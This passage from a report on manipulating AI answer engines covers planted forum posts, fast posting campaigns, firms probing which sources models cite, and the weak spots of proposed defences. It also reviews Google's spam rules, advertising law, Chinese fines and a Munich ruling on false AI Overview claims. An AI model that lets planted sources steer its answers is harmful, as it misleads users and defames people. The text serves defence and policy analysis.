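An answer engine's last chance to catch planted text is to check the finished answer. Zhang and colleagues compared each successfully manipulated report with a clean report on the same question. The average similarity was between 0.86 and 0.89, depending on the agent, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. Clean reports on the same topic scored 0.72 to 0.80 when compared with each other. The researchers conclude that checking outputs in this way doesn't work, because manipulated reports look at least as normal as clean ones.

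The comparison is less informative than it seems. A manipulated report and its clean counterpart answer the same question, while the pairs of clean reports came from across a topic and generally answered different ones, so it makes sense that the first kind of pair was more similar. A fairer baseline would compare two reports from running the same question twice without an attack. Still, the general conclusion is probably right, because adding one restaurant changes very little of a long report. An operator also wouldn't have a known clean report to compare with.

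Checking specific claims looks more promising than checking the whole text. An engine could list every product it recommends and flag those that only one forum comment supports. Many legitimate recommendations would also be flagged, but the engine could search again for flagged products instead of deleting them. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this.

*Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search* (2026) proposes another check, on whether an answer discloses a source's ties to what the source recommends. A review site may state that it earns a commission on sales, but that doesn't help users if the engine repeats the recommendation without the disclosure. The check needs evidence of the tie, so it works better for open affiliate marketing than for secret campaigns.

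### Proposals that nobody has tested

Liu and colleagues suggest several defences based on their live experiments, but they haven't tested any of them. The first is to limit how much each site contributes, though they accept this could harm answers to narrow questions that depend on specialised sources. The second is to use a page's origin in the rankings, for instance by giving less weight to recent posts on sites that are easy to post on.

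An answer engine that weighs claims by their origin would have to verify that origin. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), the stated source of a claim changes how much weight models give it, even when nothing confirms that the source is real. A planted comment that attributes its claim to a health agency could therefore gain weight in such an engine unless the engine checked the agency's own site.

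Their third suggestion is to look for unusual timing, such as many posts on one subject at nearly the same time or a page that an engine cites very soon after publication. This check would probably have flagged the $14 campaign, which published 13 posts in 28 minutes. It might also flag genuine posts about a product recall, when hundreds of customers write about the same fault in one afternoon. A campaign could avoid detection by spreading its posts over months. To catch a new comment in an old thread, the engine would need the comment's date, because the page's date would make the text look well established.

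Finally, an engine could warn users when its citations are unusually recent, come mostly from one site or come from sites where anyone can post. A warning avoids the main drawback of blocking because it keeps the forum's evidence in the answer. But it leaves users to decide what to believe, and if it appeared on every restaurant question, people would soon stop reading it. Liu and colleagues expect warnings to make users more aware of the sources but not to remove the risk.

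Combining defences should work better than relying on any one of them. *SilentRetrieval* found the strongest protection when it combined filters on retrieved documents with limits on how much each document could influence the answer. The benefit will be smaller if all the defences miss the same attacks, and a short, fluent recommendation in a popular thread could get past most of those described here. Attackers can also change their methods. *ProGRank* (2026) cites benchmarks in which attacks tailored to the defences weakened many of them.

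The six companies that acknowledged Liu and colleagues' report, including OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, said they would consider the findings when improving their products, which doesn't commit them to any particular defence. Outsiders could check for progress by rerunning the live tests with new invented topics and comparing how many engines cite the posts and repeat their markers.

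## Search-engine rules and the law

Search companies' spam rules and advertising law can punish people who plant text, while a filter inside an answer engine can only block the text. The spam rules and the law work best against a business that owns a website or advertises under its own name, and much less well against an anonymous Reddit commenter.

### Google's change of 15 May 2026

Google used to define spam as techniques that deceive users or manipulate its search systems into ranking content highly. On 15 May it expanded the definition to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Schwartz prints both versions in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*.

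According to PPC Land (2026), Google described the change as a clarification that its policies cover all of Google Search. That description has some basis, because Google's AI features draw on its ordinary index and ranking systems, so a site that Google had demoted for spam was probably already less likely to appear in AI answers. But the old wording mentioned only rankings, so a marketer could have argued that it did not cover AI answers.

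The penalties have not changed. A site that breaks the rules may rank lower or be left out of the results. Google finds violations with automated systems and with human reviewers, who can impose a penalty called a manual action. If a site keeps trying to get around the rules, Google may remove more of its pages or exclude it from features such as Top Stories.

Some of the older rules fit the campaigns described earlier. One forbids "scaled content abuse", generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings. Under Google's guide for website owners, site owners break this rule if they write a separate page for every search the model might run (its "query fan-out") mainly to influence rankings or AI responses. Another rule forbids buying expired domains and filling them with worthless content to manipulate rankings. Reboot Online used expired domains in its test, but the test influenced ChatGPT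 and Perplexity, where a Google penalty has no direct effect.

The rules are less clear on paid mentions. Google's spam policies have no category for "inauthentic mentions", although PPC Land lists them among the prohibited practices. The phrase comes from the guide for website owners, which only advises against chasing such mentions. The spam policies forbid paying for posts with links that are meant to improve rankings, and give forum comments with optimised links as an example of spam. To act against a post that only names a brand, Google would have to use its new general definition or its rule against spam posted by users.

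Enforcement may also take years. Lily Ray, a search marketing executive, compared the advice on mentions to Penguin, Google's 2012 update against unnatural links. PPC Land points out that Google didn't fully deploy its SpamBrain system against link spam until December 2022. Paid mentions are arguably harder to detect, since a link identifies the site it is meant to help.

### Penalties and anonymous comments

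A manual action hurts someone who owns a website and needs visitors from Google, but someone who plants a comment on Reddit may not have a website or need those visitors. In its policies, Google counts spammy forum posts as spam and acknowledges that site owners often don't know about them. Google could demote the thread, but this would also bury the honest replies. It is very unlikely to remove Reddit, whose posts it pays to use. The poster might lose an account but could easily create another.

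Google could instead penalise the brand the comment recommends. It would need evidence that the brand was responsible, because otherwise a company could get a competitor punished by planting clumsy praise for it.

### The site reputation policy

Google also has a policy against borrowing another site's reputation. It applies when a site publishes someone else's content mainly because the site already ranks well. One of Google's examples is a medical site that hosts an advertising page about the best casinos. The tactic works because Google generally presumes that a new page is as good as the rest of its domain.

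A planted comment on a popular thread exploits reputation in much the same way, but the policy doesn't cover it because Google exempts sites designed for user-generated content, including forums and comment sections. The exemption makes sense, since almost everything on a forum comes from third parties. Google also exempts press release services, although promotional press releases get into AI answers too.

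Since 30 August 2026 the policy has been weaker in the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Google announced the change in *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) after discussions with the European Commission, which had opened an investigation in November 2025 under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest technology companies.

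Outside the EEA, a manual action still affects the offending pages directly. Within the EEA, Google may treat those pages as separate from the rest of the site, so that they gradually lose the benefit of its reputation and rank on their own merits. Google said it still worried that an overbroad reading of the law could prevent it from dealing with real threats to its results.

The announcement concerns search results and doesn't mention AI answers. If the difference carries over to AI Overviews, the same question could produce an answer based on a paid casino page for a user in Paris but not for one in New York.

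### Rules at other companies

Under Microsoft's guidelines for website owners, Bing may demote or remove pages that attempt prompt injection, but that rule doesn't cover planted recommendations. Google and Bing signalled in February 2026 that sites shouldn't keep separate versions of their pages for AI crawlers, according to PPC Land. OpenAI's usage policies bind the people who use its products, so they could apply to an agency that writes fake customer posts with ChatGPT, but not to one that pays people to write them by hand.

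An engine can also filter content without penalising anyone. When the Chinese company DeepSeek opened its search system to developers on 17 October, it said the system would filter out GEO manipulation and low-quality AI text. Xunkong (2026), a Chinese commentator, noted that the announcement doesn't guarantee the filter can recognise every kind of manipulation.

### The person who posts

Advertising law already covers many planted recommendations. In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule that took effect in October 2024 prohibits businesses from writing or selling testimonials by customers who don't exist or never used the product. It also prohibits businesses from buying such testimonials if they knew or should have known they were fake. The rule isn't limited to review sites, because a testimonial can be any promotional message that consumers are likely to believe reflects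 a customer's experience. Under the FTC's guidance on endorsements, hiding a payment can be deceptive even if the praise is sincere.

UK law has specifically banned fake reviews since April 2025, and the Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. EU law also bans fake consumer reviews and forbids traders to pose as consumers.

These laws apply whether or not an AI system repeats the post. An investigator has to show that the post was false or hid a payment, and identify who was behind it. A link in an AI answer is little help, because it may lead to a thread with 200 comments without indicating which one the engine used, and it can't show who paid. The investigator would need contracts, payment records or account data from the platform.

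The clearest examples of fines come from China. In June 2026 the market regulator in Beijing's Chaoyang district fined Baifu, a company that sells GEO services, 50,000 yuan (about $7,000). According to DoNews (2026), Baifu had advertised an overall score of 99.6, a market share of 49% and a renewal rate of 99%. It had adapted these figures from competitors' advertising and, to improve its ranking in AI search, paid an intermediary to publish them on several platforms. Inspectors also found that Baifu had bought the six award plaques on its office wall for a total of 2,400 yuan. The company apologised and said no client had suffered.

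ITHome (2026) reported a similar fine in Shenzhen in October. A small GEO company had probed AI models to learn what they tended to cite, then invented industry scores and posted them on several social platforms. The regulator found that this was false advertising under China's unfair competition law and its rules for online competition.

The regulators didn't need to prove that a planted post had changed a particular answer. Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi (2026), competition-law scholars at Nankai University, explain that invented rankings can be false advertising even if no AI cites them and no customer believes them. It also doesn't matter if the recommendation appears in only some answers, though this may affect the size of the fine.

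Accusing someone of disrupting the AI service itself requires more evidence. Chen and Zhu argue that one bad answer isn't enough, because the same question can produce different answers. They suggest combining repeated tests over time with records of unusual citations and of when the posts went up. Even then, the service hasn't necessarily been disrupted in the legal sense just because it cites false information.

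Baifu was also a relatively easy target because it promoted itself on its own website and inspectors could visit its office. Neither would be true of an agency that works through dozens of anonymous accounts for a client who denies knowing about it. Chen and Zhu would hold both the client and the agency responsible if they knew the claims were false, and they want both to keep records of what they published, where and when.

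### The engine

A regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ruled on 28 May that Google was directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews. In January, searches for a publisher's name and the German word for "scam" had produced overviews that began with "Yes" and linked the publisher to companies that trap customers in subscriptions. The court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims about the publisher and its subsidiary, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation.

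Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information. German courts had generally held search engines liable only after someone notified them of an obvious violation. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* sets out why the court refused to treat an AI Overview in the same way:

- The overview used its own words and structure, with headings and advice that none of the sources contained.
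- None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the dubious companies, and the first one cited didn't mention the publishers at all. The court gave this the most weight.
- The publishers couldn't sue the source websites over claims those sites had never made, so without a case against Google they would have had no adequate remedy.

The court therefore treated the overview as Google's own content, so Google couldn't use the protection EU law gives to companies that host other people's posts. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. The ruling is a preliminary injunction, and Google said it would appeal, according to Security Management. In September 2025 a court in Frankfurt had also accepted that a false overview could be unlawful, but it dismissed that case because the overview was not false.

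Nobody had planted anything in the Munich case. If an overview accurately repeated a planted smear from Reddit, two of the court's three reasons would be weaker, because the claim would appear in a source and the victim could in principle sue its author. But an anonymous author may be impossible to find, which could still leave the victim without a remedy. The court's third reason, about Google's own words, would still apply.

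The way the court treated evidence would also help a victim. Because the main factual claims damaged the publishers' reputations, Google had to prove them true. It pointed to complaints on review sites and in forums. The court found that the reviews were about poor service rather than subscription traps, and that review sites don't verify what people post. Google also argued that users could check the links, but the court replied that readers may take a self-contained answer at face value.

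The publishers had to prove what the overview said, but not how the AI produced it. They had copies from 20 and 26 January, which mattered because the text later changed. A victim who had only the cited link would have a much weaker case, since the page might not contain the false claim.

The ruling offers little protection against planted praise. The publishers won because the overview harmed their reputation as companies. An engine that recommends a useless supplement damages nobody's reputation, so a customer who buys the supplement would need a different legal claim.

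### The platform

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform is generally not liable for an illegal post unless it knows about the post and fails to act quickly. It must give people a way to report illegal content, but it has no general duty to monitor what its users write. It must also let users declare that a post is advertising, though this does little to expose advertisers who want to stay hidden.

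The largest platforms, such as YouTube and Wikipedia, must also assess and reduce serious risks from their services, including risks from fake accounts and automated manipulation. This duty could cover a large astroturfing campaign, but it fits a single planted recommendation less well because it concerns risks to society, such as harm to public health or elections. To hold a platform liable for one post, a claimant would normally need evidence that the post was illegal and that the platform knew about it, and a citation in an AI answer does not prove either.

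### Where optimisation becomes manipulation

The GEO industry argues that companies should be able to make it easy for AI systems to find accurate information about them. Answers are more useful if they contain a product's current price and correct specifications. Marketers also object to Google's advice to concentrate on their own websites. CXL's *Google’s AI search optimization guide is right about the basics* cites an estimate that about 75% of what drives citations is on other sites. It argues that real participation in forums "isn't manipulation; it's distribution". CXL is a marketing firm, but the distinction is sound as long as participants say whom they work for.

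Google mostly considers whether someone published content mainly to manipulate its systems, while the test in advertising law is whether the content misleads people. The table gives a rough comparison.

| Practice | Google's spam policies | Advertising law in the US, UK and EU |
|---|---|---|
| A manufacturer publishes accurate specifications on its website | Allowed | Lawful |
| It publishes hundreds of accurate but nearly identical pages to get into AI answers | Spam | Usually lawful |
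| An employee recommends the product in a forum and names the employer | No specific ban | Lawful if the claims are true |
| An agency poses as a customer and names the product without a link | The general definition may apply | Unlawful |

Chen and Zhu take a similar view of Chinese law. They write that ordinary GEO is legal, and that publishing the same information many times doesn't by itself make it illegal. In their view, legality depends on whether the content is true, whether people can recognise it as advertising, and whether it misleads them. They consider a campaign harder to judge if each post is accurate but the posts together give a one-sided picture.

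Chinese organisations have tried to write more detailed rules since the March broadcast about the invented smartwatch. In April more than 40 of them launched an initiative for responsible GEO, and in June a guide based on it described nine kinds of risk, according to Fan (2026). Pentzek (2026), in *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal*, describes voluntary standards for contracts, pricing, manipulation and measuring results. Binding rules may follow. According to GALA's *Regulating AI Marketing in China*, the same programme's exposé of targeted advertising a decade ago led to several years of enforcement and a major revision of the advertising law.

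Some of the organisations that write the standards also sell GEO. Xinhua (2026), China's state news agency, reported in October that its website's GEO service had got one car maker into the top three recommendations 98% of the time. This is a sales claim. The website also says it led the drafting of China's first standard for trustworthy GEO. At the same event, the president of the China Advertising Association condemned the poisoning of AI sources and praised content from central state media as highly credible. If engines give such outlets extra weight, paid promotion there could mislead users more effectively than an anonymous post, unless the AI answer labels it as paid.
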